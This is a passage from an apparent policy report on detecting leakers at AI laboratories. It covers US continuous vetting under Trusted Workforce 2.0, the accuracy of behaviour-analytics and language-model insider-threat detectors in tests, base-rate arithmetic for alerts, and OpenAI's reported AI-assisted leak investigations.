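Laatsch told the agent that colleagues would struggle to open a case on him without his knowledge, because they would have to change his permissions and he would notice. By then the FBI had been investigating him for about two months. His knowledge of his own agency's system did not help him against outside investigators, which is one reason for an employer to have people outside the monitoring team monitor that team's members.

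Still, the FBI investigated only because the foreign government passed on his email. ClearanceJobs compares him with Jonathan and Diana Toebbe, who offered US Navy nuclear secrets to Brazil in 2020 and were also exposed by the country they approached. A company that was offered a competitor's AI secrets might report the offer for fear of prosecution. A hostile state would have no such reason, and its intelligence service could advise the employee on how to avoid attention.

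## Trusted Workforce 2.0: continuous checks on cleared people

The US government is putting several million people under continuous vetting in a reform called Trusted Workforce 2.0. These checks look at cleared people's lives outside work, whereas the Defense Intelligence Agency's monitoring covered what Nathan Laatsch did on its computers. Unlike the warnings about Jack Teixeira, a police record found through vetting can reach security officials without passing through a supervisor who would rather keep quiet. The government has also begun to offer AI companies help with vetting their own staff.

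### Why the government stopped waiting five or ten years

Under the old system, investigators re-examined people with top secret clearances about every five years and people with secret clearances about every ten. Between those reviews, the government depended mostly on cleared people and their colleagues to report problems.

In June 2008, President George W. Bush issued Executive Order 13467, which allowed agencies to check a cleared person's records at any time. The order also created the Performance Accountability Council, a group of senior officials who oversee vetting reform. Periodic reinvestigation remained the norm, however.

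In September 2013 Aaron Alexis, a Navy contractor with a secret clearance, shot and killed 12 people at the Washington Navy Yard. He had received the clearance in 2008, so his next full background investigation was still years away. Texas police had arrested him in 2010 over a gunshot in his apartment, and a few weeks before the attack he told Rhode Island police that he was hearing voices. Government reviews of the shooting recommended automated checks between investigations. Record checks suit cases like his better than they suit leaks, because violence often brings a person to the attention of the police and leaking usually does not.

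The council launched Trusted Workforce 2.0 in 2018 to save time as well as to catch dangerous people. In April of that year there was a backlog of about 725,000 cases, according to *Federal Workforce* (2025), a study by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. A speaker at a Senate Intelligence Committee hearing (2024) recalled that a top secret clearance had once taken about two years. The first phase of the reform concentrated on the backlog, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Transition Report* (2025). Ending routine reinvestigations also frees investigators for other work, so the reform would have been attractive even if it caught no additional spies.

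### From a new record to a decision

Continuous vetting begins when an agency or contractor enrols its staff, usually in a service run by the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA). This Pentagon agency is responsible for 85 percent of national security clearance decisions, according to its *Personnel Vetting* (2025). Each person fills in a long questionnaire, gives fingerprints and consents to the checks.

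The service then searches criminal, terrorism and financial databases and public records. According to GAO, the system also uses information held by the person's own agency and inquiries that investigators make at set times or after particular events. To learn of arrests, agencies can use Rap Back, an FBI service that keeps a person's fingerprints on file and notifies the agency if police later submit matching ones.

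The council is introducing these checks in three stages, which it calls maturity states 1.25, 1.5 and 2.0. Checks at the higher states cover more sources, according to *Trusted Workforce 2.0 and NBIS*, a post on a job board's blog.

DCSA (2026) announced in May that contractors' cleared staff no longer needed periodic reinvestigations but must still submit an updated questionnaire every five years. Smith (2026) reports in *DCSA Revises Continuous Vetting Requirements for Defense Contractors* that the agency wants current information because it makes people easier to find and the automated checks more useful. A database search can go wrong because someone has moved or changed their name.

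A new record that matches an enrolled person produces an alert. A reviewer must confirm that the record belongs to that person, not to someone with a similar name. The reviewer also checks whether security officials already know about the matter and whether it is serious enough to pursue. An arrest for selling drugs needs follow-up, but an old parking fine may not.

If the alert proves valid, the security office may ask the person for an explanation, or for proof that they are repaying a debt. In more serious cases, investigators collect police and court documents and interview the person, and sometimes neighbours or colleagues.

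An adjudicator, an official who applies the government's clearance guidelines, then decides whether the person can still be trusted. Under the guidelines, the adjudicator considers how recent and serious the conduct was, and whether the person has dealt with it. Most problems don't end a career. The person may keep the clearance, sometimes with a warning or conditions, or the agency may suspend access while the inquiry continues. To revoke a clearance, an agency normally has to give the person written reasons and a chance to respond.

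Suspending someone's access matters most for stopping a leak, because it takes effect before anyone has proved anything. But an agency can only do this after it notices a problem, and the person still knows any secrets they have already learned.

### Where the reform stood in June 2026

According to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* for April to June 2026, DCSA stopped offering the old reinvestigations at the end of June, with a few exceptions. It will finish those that agencies had already ordered. The number of reinvestigations agencies scheduled had already fallen from 7,716 in the first quarter of 2025 to 73 in the second quarter of 2026.

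By then, continuous vetting covered 78 percent of the people the council was counting, up from 72 percent nine months earlier. The council expects the figure to rise as it enrols the remaining "non-sensitive public trust" staff and, from the summer of 2027, low-risk staff. Misconduct by public trust staff could damage confidence in the government without affecting national security. Coverage of this group doubled over the same nine months, from 27 to 54 percent, but the council had aimed to enrol the whole group by September 2025.

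The national security workforce, which has access to the most sensitive information, is further ahead. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* lists it at state 1.5, with state 2.0 expected in fiscal 2028. Most public trust staff whom DCSA has enrolled have also moved from 1.25 to 1.5.

The council rated its own progress on managing risk as "Poor", the second-lowest of five grades, because delays in improving continuous vetting had limited its effectiveness. It rated its progress on each of the other three goals, which concern speed, waste and applicants' experience, as "Fair".

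Software is the main cause of delays in the move to Trusted Workforce 2.0, which depends on the National Background Investigation Services, an IT system that the Pentagon has been delivering in pieces since 2016. A speaker at a 2024 Senate hearing called the system's recent history a disaster, and the Government Accountability Office found that the Pentagon lacked a reliable schedule or cost estimate for it. An AI company with modern systems and a few dozen staff could avoid most of these problems.

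Enrolment figures also overstate how many people the system is checking. In 2025 DCSA's director confirmed to GAO that the agency was not yet vetting every public trust employee it had enrolled. Biometric Update's *TSA moves toward FBI national security checks as audit exposes identity failures* describes a related failure, in which an audit of airport workers found inaccurate identity information and some workers missing from the FBI's continuous criminal-record monitoring. These workers were not cleared staff, but the same mistake would be dangerous in any vetting programme, because someone the system has stopped checking produces no alerts and so looks the same as someone with a clean record.

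### Many alerts, few of them about spying

People still have to resolve what the automated checks find. Between April and June 2026, the number of pending follow-up cases from alerts rose from 9,000 to 27,000, according to the council's supplementary figures. The council blamed these cases and rising demand from the military and other agencies for a growing queue of investigations.

LaToya Coleman, a security executive at the contractor MANTECH, told a government advisory committee in September that unresolved alerts had kept some employees from moving to new jobs or programmes (Jamison, 2026, *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting*). A DCSA official said the agency had trouble contacting some of the people whose records had produced alerts.

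The alert rate depends on what an agency counts as an alert. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) told the same committee that it had handled more than 500,000 alerts in one quarter and took an average of 13 days to review them. It considered 92 percent low risk, 6 percent medium and 2 percent high. DCSA's service covers far more people, about 3.8 million by the figures in Jamison's article, yet the council's chart of its alerts goes up to only 180,000 a quarter. DHS may be counting every automated match, and DCSA only those that need a person's attention. By DCSA's count, the rate is below about one alert per 20 people each quarter.

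The council separates alerts about matters that someone had already reported from alerts that gave security officials new information. The second group is the better measure of what automation adds, since officials would already know about an arrest that an employee had reported. The council says continuous vetting keeps producing new and useful information, but it charts the two kinds of alert without stating what share were new.

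Very few alerts can concern espionage. Two percent of 500,000 is 10,000 high-risk alerts a quarter, or 40,000 a year, at DHS alone. Herbig's 67 recent offenders, who began spying between 1990 and 2015, average fewer than three a year across the whole country. Even if all of them had worked at DHS and set off a high-risk alert, only about one such alert in 15,000 would have concerned a spy. Some spies have certainly gone uncaught, but if the true number were a hundred times higher, the share would still be about one in 150.

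The alerts can still be useful, because most of them concern problems other than spying or leaking. A cleared person with a violent partner, a drinking problem or a fraud conviction may be a risk without being a spy. But an employer that cares only about leaks would collect a lot of private information to find very few leakers.

GAO's survey is the best outside evidence on whether the people running the system think it works. GAO surveyed 45 agencies, which together employ about 80 percent of federal staff, and all responded. It also surveyed 626 contractors, and 48 percent responded.

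| Effect on managing risk when bringing in new staff | Agencies | Contractors (estimated) |
|---|---|---|
| Improved | 51% | 22% |
| No change | 27% | 45% |
| Reduced | 9% | 8% |
| No basis to judge | 13% | 25% |

At least 31 agencies credited continuous vetting or similar automated checks with benefits such as lower risk or lower cost. Contractors may have been less positive partly because they see less of the process. An estimated 35 percent of them had at least some difficulty getting information about investigations that followed alerts.

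The survey measured opinions in 2024, and its main risk question was about new staff. It did not cover how many spies or leakers the checks had found among existing staff. An agency could truthfully report better risk management because it now learns about arrests sooner, yet be as vulnerable as before to a trusted analyst who leaks secrets but has never broken any other law.

### What the records can see

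Frequent checks solve the problem of spying that starts and ends between reviews. Only 12 of Herbig's 67 recent offenders were active for five years or longer, so a review every five years could have missed most of the others. But frequent checks help only if there is something to find, which depends on why a person is spying.

| Motive in Herbig's study | Records that might show it | What would leave no record |
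|---|---|---|
| Money (28% of motives after 1990) | Missed payments, bankruptcy, unexplained wealth | Greed in someone without debts |
| Divided loyalties (22%) | Foreign travel, relatives abroad | Private sympathy with another country |
| Disgruntlement | A formal complaint or disciplinary file | Resentment that the person hides |
| Ingratiation | Occasionally, travel or contact with the recruiter | The wish to please a friend or lover |
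| Recognition | Public boasting, if anyone looks for it | Feeling undervalued |

Money is the easiest motive to detect from records, and the case of Aldrich Ames shows both the strength and the limits of financial checks. Ames, a CIA officer who sold secrets to Moscow from 1985, had money troubles before he began and conspicuous wealth afterwards, including a $540,000 house bought with cash. A system that compared property records with government salaries could have flagged the house at once. But colleagues had also noticed his wealth, and the FBI did not arrest him until 1994. A quicker alert would have helped only if somebody had then pressed him for an explanation.

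Most of the recent spies Herbig studied were unpaid, so they had no such income to trace. Ana Montes, a Defense Intelligence Agency analyst, spied for Cuba out of conviction until her arrest in 2001, and her bank account would have looked much like any other government employee's.

Record checks also flag many innocent people. Debt is common, as left-wing friendships were among scientists in the 1940s, and most people in debt would never sell a secret. Debt has one advantage as a warning sign, which is that an employer can help with it. A loan or financial advice might remove the problem before a recruiter exploits it, but this only works if staff trust the employer not to treat the debt as the start of a disloyalty case.

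Financial checks would probably be even less useful to an AI laboratory. Senior AI researchers are often so well paid that neither debt nor an expensive house would be much of a warning sign. The laboratory would have to look for non-financial motives, which official databases record least well.

### What AI could add

DCSA has started to use AI in its background checks. One official wants AI to make "little tiny decisions, and then bring that up to a human" (quoted in DiMolfetta, 2026, *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*). By June 2026, 39 agencies were already using a service with simpler automation to adjudicate some easy cases without a manual review.

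Much of the work in continuous vetting consists of small decisions of this kind. AI could check whether two records refer to the same person, discard duplicates and summarise a court file for an investigator. At DHS, where about 460,000 alerts in a quarter turned out to be low risk, even a modest improvement would save a lot of labour. But wrongly dismissed alerts would be hard to notice because nobody looks at a closed alert again, so an agency would need people to recheck a random sample of them.

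A laboratory would save much less because it would have so few alerts. At DCSA's rate, 40 staff would produce fewer than two alerts a quarter, and one experienced investigator could look into each thoroughly. The government's follow-up cases are growing in number because its workforce is so large, and a small employer would not have that problem.

AI could make a bigger difference by reading material that current checks leave out. A government directive allows agencies to collect public social media posts for vetting, but most have avoided doing so, partly because they lack the people and expertise to review the posts, according to ClearanceJobs' *Security clearance reform*. AI would remove much of that obstacle. Posts can show anger at an employer or devotion to a foreign cause, which would not appear in a credit report.

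They can also show many harmless opinions. The same blog describes a contractor who had more than a passing interest in the QAnon conspiracy theory and a militia movement, but overcame the resulting concerns and received a clearance. Somebody had to consider what that interest meant in that person's life. An automated reader that treated it as disqualifying would repeat the Army's mistake with Oppenheimer's associates on a much larger scale. A careful leaker could also easily evade such a reader by posting nothing.

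### The risk of keeping the files

The records that a vetting system collects can themselves be stolen. In 2015 the Office of Personnel Management, which then handled most federal background checks, disclosed that hackers had taken the background investigation records of 21.5 million people. Most had applied for a job or a clearance, but about 1.8 million were spouses, partners and others who had not. The hackers also took some 5.6 million sets of fingerprints. US officials attributed the theft to China.

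The questionnaires in those files ask about debts, drug use, mental health treatment, foreign relatives and past addresses. Investigators need that information to judge whether somebody is vulnerable to pressure, and a foreign intelligence service could use it for the same purpose. The theft also can't be undone, because people can't change their fingerprints or family history as they could a stolen password.

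Security has improved since then, with some lapses. In 2024 GAO reported that DCSA had chosen the protections for its vetting systems from an outdated version of government guidance. By the time of the 2025 study, DCSA had acted on 12 of GAO's 13 recommendations.

The danger is more concentrated at an AI monopolist. A rival that stole files on millions of government workers would still have to work out which of them mattered, while files on 40 people who all know valuable secrets would give it a list of targets and information on how to approach each one. Continuous vetting makes such files more useful to a thief by keeping them up to date. A laboratory could reduce the risk by storing only the outcome of each check, but then its AI would have no history in which to look for gradual changes.

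### Vetting the staff of AI laboratories

The government has offered to help AI companies with this work. In early June 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), usually called Memorandum 11. It gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the Director of National Intelligence and the National Security Agency 120 days, until early October, to form partnerships with "willing" companies to protect advanced American AI. The partnerships may include "assisting with personnel vetting," along with other help such as sharing threat intelligence and testing security together.

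*National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*, a commentary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes the partnerships as voluntary for companies. The memorandum does not specify what standard staff would have to meet, which records the government would search or whether someone who failed could appeal. It does not require a clearance for work on an advanced model.

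Federal law requires written consent before agencies obtain criminal history information for national security checks, and it limits what they may do with the results, according to Biometric Update's account of the airport workers. A government that vetted a company's staff might therefore be able to tell the employer only whether someone had passed or failed. In that case, the laboratory's AI could not combine a person's arrest or debt with information from their messages.

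Government agencies, Congress and the laboratories themselves could all require more than the memorandum does. Agencies already require clearances for staff who work on classified contracts, and they could write vetting rules into other AI contracts. Memorandum 11 directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. Those policies concern matters such as reliable AI and keeping suppliers from disabling systems the military depends on, so refusing to help with vetting would not obviously breach them. Still, a company that depends on government business may find it hard to refuse a voluntary offer. Congress could require vetting by law for anyone with access to certain models. A laboratory could also make checks a condition of employment, though it could not search the government's restricted databases on its own.

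Foreign staff are the most likely to face compulsory measures. Homeland Security News Wire's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* reports that officials considered barring foreign employees of American laboratories from the most advanced models, but dropped the idea from a June executive order after companies objected. An export-control letter later that month briefly cut off Anthropic's foreign employees from two of its models. The article argues for a published framework that matches checks to the risk of each person's access, and identifies unreleased models, model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) and source code as the main concerns.

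A laboratory would lose far less talent through vetting than through a ban, and clear rules would let people know whether they could stay. But American databases contain little about someone who grew up elsewhere, and a foreign government's files can be hard to trust. British officials discounted the German report on Klaus Fuchs because of its source. An authoritarian government today could invent a criminal record for a dissident or withhold information about one of its own agents.

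The memorandum's other kind of help, threat intelligence, may be more useful than the record checks. Intercepted Soviet cables exposed Fuchs and Hall, and a foreign government's tip exposed Laatsch. No private employer can intercept a rival state's communications. If American intelligence learned that a foreign service was trying to recruit someone at a particular laboratory, a prompt warning could do more to prevent a leak than years of credit reports.

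Accepting government help with vetting would give the government considerable power over the company. An agency that vetted 40 people could fail the researcher who best understood a system, or the one most likely to report its misuse, and so remove them. A secret finding could also make staff more obedient, as Peer de Silva hoped suspicion would make Oppenheimer. Giving staff a right to see the reasons for a finding and appeal to someone independent would reduce that danger, but the intelligence agencies might refuse to reveal how they had learned of the problem.

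## How well behaviour analytics finds insiders in tests

Behaviour analytics looks at what people do on their employer's computers, whereas background checks look for trouble outside work, and many leakers have none that a database would record. Some recent detectors catch more than 90 percent of the malicious activity in tests and flag only about 1 percent of the innocent activity. But almost all of these tests use invented employees, and malicious insiders are far more common among them than in a real organisation. If a detector had the same error rates there, most of the people it flagged would be innocent.

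### From logs to an alert

Logs record separate events, such as a login, a copied file or a sent email. The software groups these events by user and day, then describes each user's day with a set of numbers called features. Kausar, Muallem and colleagues (2026), in *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework Combining Multi-Agent Simulation, Layered SIEM Correlation*, used features for after-hours activity, file copying, suspicious web visits, emails to outside addresses and attachments, among others. (SIEM software gathers an organisation's security records in one place.)

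The software then compares the day's activity with a baseline, usually the user's own past. For example, an engineer might open 20 files a day on average, with a standard deviation (a measure of how much the number usually varies) of 5. If she opens 60 today, she is (60 − 20) / 5 = 8 standard deviations above her average, which is extremely unusual for her.

Her colleagues' activity provides another baseline. If everyone on her team opened about 55 files today because a product release was due, her 60 would look ordinary. This comparison works badly when the colleagues have bad habits, as some did in Jack Teixeira's unit.

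The software repeats these comparisons for every feature and combines the results into a single score. It may add up the departures, with more weight on the most worrying ones, or use a neural network like Elbasheer and Akinfaderin's. A high score only means the day was unusual, and a new project, a deadline or a sick child can also change when and how somebody works.

The software sends an alert whenever a score passes a threshold. A lower threshold catches more insiders but also flags more innocent people. Kausar and colleagues measured this trade-off in a simulated workplace with eight malicious insiders. Raising the threshold of a rule-based detector from 3 to 7 increased the share of flagged people who were insiders from 35 to 46 percent. But it reduced the share of insiders caught from 91 to 75 percent and tripled the time needed to catch them.

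Waiting until several kinds of evidence agree also reduces false alerts. In the same simulation, this rule cut confirmed false alerts from 49 per run to an average of 0.2. But the detector went from missing none of the insiders to missing 16 percent, and it took more than three times as long to confirm the rest. That delay may be acceptable if an employee is copying files over several months, but it is much more harmful if the secret is a single idea.

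### What language models add

A language model can analyse the text of a person's emails, which a count of those emails doesn't capture. In *DMFI*, Kong, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained one language model to score the content of emails and web pages and another to score a short summary of when and where the user acted, what they did, and which files, websites or other objects were involved. A small neural network then combined the scores.

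In one example, a user logs in at 1:34 in the morning, browses a shopping site, connects an external device shortly after six and visits WikiLeaks. The shopping pages get low scores. The content of the WikiLeaks page scores 0.83 out of 1, and the summary of the night's activity scores 0.93. The combined score is 0.91, above the threshold of 0.5.

Reading the content seems to have helped. On one dataset, the content model alone caught 93.1 percent of the malicious sessions and flagged 1.4 percent of the innocent ones, while the activity model caught 89.7 percent and flagged 1.9 percent. Combining the two models worked slightly better than using either one alone.

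However, the text in this test does not resemble office writing. The WikiLeaks page in the example consists of the words "spy bait bait distort evade". A model that reacts to those words may still be unable to tell a researcher who is annoyed with a manager from one who is about to leak. Kausar and colleagues found that email evidence helped almost not at all on similar data, although their features covered things like attachments and outside recipients more than what the messages meant.

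Language models can also connect weak signals from different sources. An odd login, a burst of file copying and an email to a private address may each have an innocent explanation, but together they deserve a closer look. In a test from *OrgForge-IT* (Flynt, 2026), a model reads a week of records at a time and refers anyone with at least two warning signs for investigation. The model then reads that person's full history, including Slack messages, and writes a verdict of innocent, suspicious or likely threat. The verdict lists the behaviour that caused concern, cites the records, recommends an action and gives a confidence level.

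A written case from the model is more useful to an analyst than a score alone, because the analyst can check each record it cites. But a well-written case can make a weak suspicion look strong, especially if the analyst has dozens to read and accepts the verdict without checking the records.

A rule that requires two warning signs misses anyone who shows only one. One of Flynt's invented employees carelessly puts a password into shared code and does nothing else wrong. The rule would not flag him, so Flynt added a separate scan for single events serious enough to need attention. A laboratory would need something similar for accidental disclosures.

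### A real company with inserted attacks

The most realistic tests are more than ten years old. In the early 2010s DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded a programme called ADAMS (Anomaly Detection at Multiple Scales). As part of it, *Detecting Insider Threats in a Real Corporate Database of Computer Usage Activity* (Senator, Goldberg and colleagues, 2013) tested detectors on records from staff computers at a real company.

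The researchers could not wait for real insiders to appear and would not have known who they were, so a separate team led by CERT, a security centre at Carnegie Mellon University, devised realistic attacks and inserted traces of them into the company's records. Senator and colleagues then ran several types of detector. Some searched for known patterns of misconduct, and others for unusual combinations of features, unusual sequences of events or changes in the relationships among users and computers.

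*Detecting Unknown Insider Threat Scenarios*, a follow-up study by Young, Memory and colleagues, used eight months of records from about 5,500 users, ending in April 2013. The developers did not know what the attacks would be or when they would happen, and did not train the system on labelled examples. They could still detect a wide variety of the attacks by combining many detectors. This matters because a real leaker may do something the system's designers had not imagined.

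The innocent activity in these tests was real, including odd hours and sudden changes of routine that a simulated office may lack. That makes them a harder and fairer test of false alarms. The attacks were fictional, however, and real insiders may behave differently from the ones a security team imagines. The researchers also had to assume that everyone else at the company was innocent. If one of the 5,500 users had really been stealing secrets, an alert about that person would have counted as a false alarm.

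### The standard dataset and its many insiders

Few companies will let outsiders study detailed records of their staff, so most researchers have used the CERT Insider Threat Dataset, a collection of synthetic logs from the same Carnegie Mellon centre. Kausar and colleagues wrongly call it a real enterprise dataset.

*LLMs for Zero-Shot Threat Detection via Structured Risk Indicators* (Alghamdi, Layeghy and Portmann, 2026) describes one widely used version, which contains about 80 million log entries from 2,000 invented employees over 18 months. Ninety-nine of the employees, or about one in 20, are insiders who leak data, steal intellectual property or sabotage computer systems.

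Nobody knows the rate of insiders in real organisations, but it is surely far lower than in the dataset. Los Alamos had roughly one known spy for every 2,000 person-years. At that rate, the dataset's workforce would include one or two insiders over 18 months instead of 99. The comparison is rough, partly because employees who take files to a new job are more common than spies. But even if the real rate were ten times the Los Alamos rate, the dataset would still have more than six times too many insiders.

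A test needs more insiders than a real workplace is likely to have, because with only one or two it could not measure the detection rate with any confidence. The extra insiders need not distort the detection rate, which is calculated only from insiders, or the false alarm rate, which is calculated only from innocent staff. But they do raise precision, the share of flagged people who are guilty, because it depends on how many people are in each group.

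Researchers often raise the share of malicious activity further when they choose a sample. Kong and colleagues used about four innocent sessions for every malicious one, where a session is one user's activity on one day. Their detector caught 93.8 percent of the malicious sessions and flagged 1.1 percent of the innocent ones, so 94.5 percent of the sessions it flagged were malicious. They trained it on labelled examples of malicious behaviour from the same simulation. A laboratory that has never caught a leaker would have no such examples from its own staff.

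Kausar and colleagues tested their system on 76,622 user-days, of which 1.26 percent were malicious, a more realistic share. It caught 81 percent of the insiders, and 58 percent of the people it flagged were insiders. But the published rates imply that about 70 of the 252 users in the sample were insiders. If so, the system flagged about 42 of the 182 innocent users, or 23 percent, during the 501 days. A simpler rule-based detector caught every insider but flagged about 80 percent of the innocent users.

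Results on CERT data may also be inflated because the data are too easy. Flynt cites a comparison in which existing detectors had an average F1 of 0.99 on CERT and 0.83 on a newer simulated dataset called Chimera. F1 combines precision and the detection rate into one score, where 1 is perfect. Kausar and colleagues' system scored only 0.675 on CERT, so scores also depend heavily on how researchers sample the data and whether they count people, days or single events.

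### Language models without training examples

A general-purpose language model might avoid the need for examples of past leakers, because it can already recognise data theft to some extent. Alghamdi and colleagues tested this in August 2026 with two fairly small models that anyone can download. They divided each user's logs into overlapping windows of ten events. One model gave each window 17 scores for risks such as copying to removable drives, opening sensitive files or doing things unrelated to the user's job. Another model used the sequence of scores to label each window innocent or malicious.

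The best version caught 94 percent of the malicious windows, with a precision of 49 percent. But 46 percent of the windows in the sample were malicious, so a detector that flagged everything would have had a precision of 46 percent and an F1 of 63 percent, compared with 64 percent for the real one. The published rates imply that the real detector flagged about 86 percent of the innocent windows. Alghamdi and colleagues show that the detector did better than chance, but say its precision would be lower on ordinary activity.

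The study also cannot show how often the detector would flag staff who never did anything wrong, because all of its windows come from the 99 insiders. Even the innocent windows record what those people did when they were behaving normally.

One finding supports personal baselines. When the researchers gave the larger model similar windows from the same user's past, it cleared 33 percent of the innocent windows, up from 13 percent, but still flagged the rest.

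In *An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection*, Gelman, Hastings and Kenley (2025) found a similar problem with larger commercial models. They generated 385 synthetic log entries, four of them threats, and asked Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o to find them. Both models found all four threats in each of three runs, but Sonnet 3.7 also flagged about 10 percent of the innocent entries and GPT-4o about 45 percent. Precision, the share of flagged entries that were threats, was 9.4 percent for Sonnet 3.7 and 2.3 percent for GPT-4o.

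When the researchers supplied 385 entries with no threats, Sonnet 3.7 flagged 45 and GPT-4o flagged 177. Overall accuracy is a poor measure in this test, because a program that marked every entry innocent would have scored 99 percent without catching anyone, while Sonnet 3.7 scored about 90 percent. The perfect detection rate is also weak evidence, because finding four threats out of four is compatible with a true rate as low as 40 percent.

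More recent models have done better, although on a different test. Flynt's OrgForge-IT, from March 2026, simulates 51 days in a company with three problem employees: a careless developer, a disgruntled employee and a data thief. An ordinary program determines the events and records the correct answers, while language models write only the text of the messages. Of the 2,904 records, which include emails, chat, logins and file transfers, 96.4 percent have nothing to do with the misconduct.

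Flynt tested ten models, and the main results cover only the disgruntled employee and the thief. Every model caught both. Before any misconduct began, most models flagged just one of the 48 innocent employees, but Llama 3.3 70B flagged 39, or 81 percent. Flynt concludes that using a detector that refers nearly everyone for investigation amounts to reviewing the whole staff.

Eight of the ten models also made the serious mistake of classifying a victim as suspicious or a likely threat. In the simulation, the thief, Jax, phones a colleague named Chris, and an unfamiliar device then logs in to Chris's account. All ten models connected the call with the login, but only Claude Opus 4.6 and Devstral 2 cleared Chris, because he had been working normally on his own devices the same day and the strange login did not match them.

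Claude Sonnet 4.6's written case included the fact that all of Chris's other logins that day came from his known device, but its verdict was still "suspicious". A careful analyst could have corrected the verdict by reading that case. An automatic system that suspended anyone under suspicion would have locked out Chris, who was the victim.

OrgForge-IT is probably easier than a real investigation in one respect, because some of its records have a field that marks a device as new or an address as anomalous, which the model would otherwise have to work out. The test is also small. Each model had only two people to find, and one false alarm among 48 people is compatible with an underlying false alarm rate from less than 0.1 percent to about 11 percent.

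The studies count different things, so their rates do not form a ranking:

| Detector | Malicious share of test | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kong and colleagues | About 20% of daily sessions | 94% of malicious sessions | 1.1% of innocent sessions |
| Kausar and colleagues | 1.3% of user-days | 81% of insiders | About 23% of innocent users over 501 days (calculated) |
| Alghamdi and colleagues | 46% of ten-event windows | 94% of malicious windows | About 86% of innocent windows (calculated) |
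| Gelman and colleagues, Sonnet 3.7 | 1% of log entries | 4 of 4 entries | 10% of innocent entries |
| Flynt, Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.6% of records | 2 of 2 insiders | 1 of 48 innocent staff |
| Flynt, Llama 3.3 70B | 3.6% of records | 2 of 2 insiders | 39 of 48 innocent staff |

### Two leakers among 5,000 staff

Suppose an organisation has 5,000 staff, two of whom are leaking, and a detector that catches 90 percent of leakers and wrongly flags 1 percent of innocent people. On average, it will flag 1.8 leakers (2 × 0.9) and about 50 innocent people (4,998 × 0.01), so only about 3.5 percent of the people it flags will be leakers.

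The general formula uses the base rate *b*, the detection rate *d* and the false alarm rate *f*:

precision = *db* / (*db* + *f*(1 − *b*))

Here *b* is 2 / 5,000, or 0.04 percent. Even if the detector caught every leaker, precision would rise only to 3.8 percent, because it would still flag the 50 innocent people.

For precision to reach one half, the detector must flag no more innocent people than leakers. That requires a false alarm rate of at most 1.8 / 4,998, or about 0.036 percent (one innocent person in roughly 2,800). The 1 percent rate is about 28 times too high.

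Kong and colleagues' detector had error rates very close to those in the example. If two of 5,000 sessions were malicious, its precision would fall from 94.5 percent to about 3 percent, even with the same error rates.

Even so, an alert with a precision of 3.5 percent is useful, because it raises the chance that the flagged employee is a leaker from 1 in 2,500 to about 1 in 29. That is enough to justify discreetly checking the employee's records, but not accusing them or searching their phone.

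The example also assumes that the detector judges each person once. Most detectors judge each day or session, so the same false alarm rate would produce about 50 false alerts every working day, or 12,500 in a year of 250 working days. If the false alerts were independent, 92 percent of innocent staff would trigger at least one during the year. In practice, the detector would probably keep flagging the same people, such as parents who work late at night or researchers whose projects change often.

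If the detector still caught 1.8 leakers over the year, it would have to make no more than one false alert in about 700,000 innocent user-days for half of its alerts to be correct. Kausar and colleagues' test contained only about 76,000 innocent user-days, far too few to measure such a low rate.

### A second look at each alert

Human review could help the detector reach that level. In the 5,000-person example, a reviewer could examine all 52 flagged people before anyone took action. Precision would rise to about one half if the reviewer cleared 48 of the 50 innocent people and no leakers. If the reviewer also wrongly cleared one leaker in ten, precision would be about 45 percent, and the whole process would catch 81 percent of leakers instead of 90.

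AI review could help most here. Human analysts would need weeks to do fifty thorough investigations, while AI systems could read the relevant messages, project plans and calendars the same day. They might find, for example, that someone copied thousands of files because a manager had asked for a backup.

The second review helps only if it adds information. A reviewer given the same unusual hours and file transfers that caused the alert may repeat the first detector's mistake. The eight models that misjudged Chris had already received his full history. A reviewer could do better by asking the employee or a manager for an explanation, but a real leaker would then learn of the investigation.

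### From a test to a real workplace

A detector that works in one organisation may fail in another. Kausar and colleagues trained an email classifier on messages from Enron, an American energy company, mixed with spam. They tested it on 2,000 invented emails about running buildings and equipment, 300 of which were suspicious. At its original threshold, the classifier flagged none of them. After the researchers adjusted the threshold, it caught 95 percent of the suspicious emails but flagged 94 percent of all emails.

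The detector worked much better after it was trained on examples from the new setting, with an F1 of 0.974 on types of message it had not seen. The improvement came partly from learning that words such as "access", "export" and "logs" are normal in technical work. An AI laboratory would have the same problem, since its researchers discuss model weights, access rights and large file transfers every day. It would need to train its detector on its own staff's messages, which would mean first collecting and storing a great deal of innocent conversation.

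Real insiders may also change their behaviour because they know about the monitoring. In *HBEE*, Ferrel (2026) simulated insiders who adapt to being watched. Their colleagues suspected them less than they suspected randomly chosen innocent staff, but Ferrel cautions that the simulation is not calibrated to real organisations.

A laboratory could get better evidence by repeating the ADAMS approach on its own systems. A separate team could insert traces of invented attacks into real logs without telling the people who run the detector. The false alarms would then reflect how the laboratory's own staff work, and the team could insert enough attacks over several months to estimate a detection rate. The test would still depend on the team's ideas of how a leaker behaves, and it would cover only leaks that pass through the laboratory's computers.

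## OpenAI's search for leakers in staff messages and phones

When a leak appears in the news, the employer has the leaked information itself, which a behaviour detector lacks. Investigators can search the company's files for it and see who had access. OpenAI reportedly uses AI for this search. In September 2026, a leak investigation at OpenAI went beyond the company's files to the personal phones of three safety researchers. OpenAI then dismissed all three, who say they leaked nothing.

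### Tracing a news story through company files

In February 2026 The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's security staff use a special version of ChatGPT to look for leakers. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT* summarises how it works. The staff give the system the text of a news story about the company's internal affairs. The system can read internal documents and employees' email and Slack messages. It looks for files and chat channels that contain the published information, shows who had access to them, and suggests possible sources.

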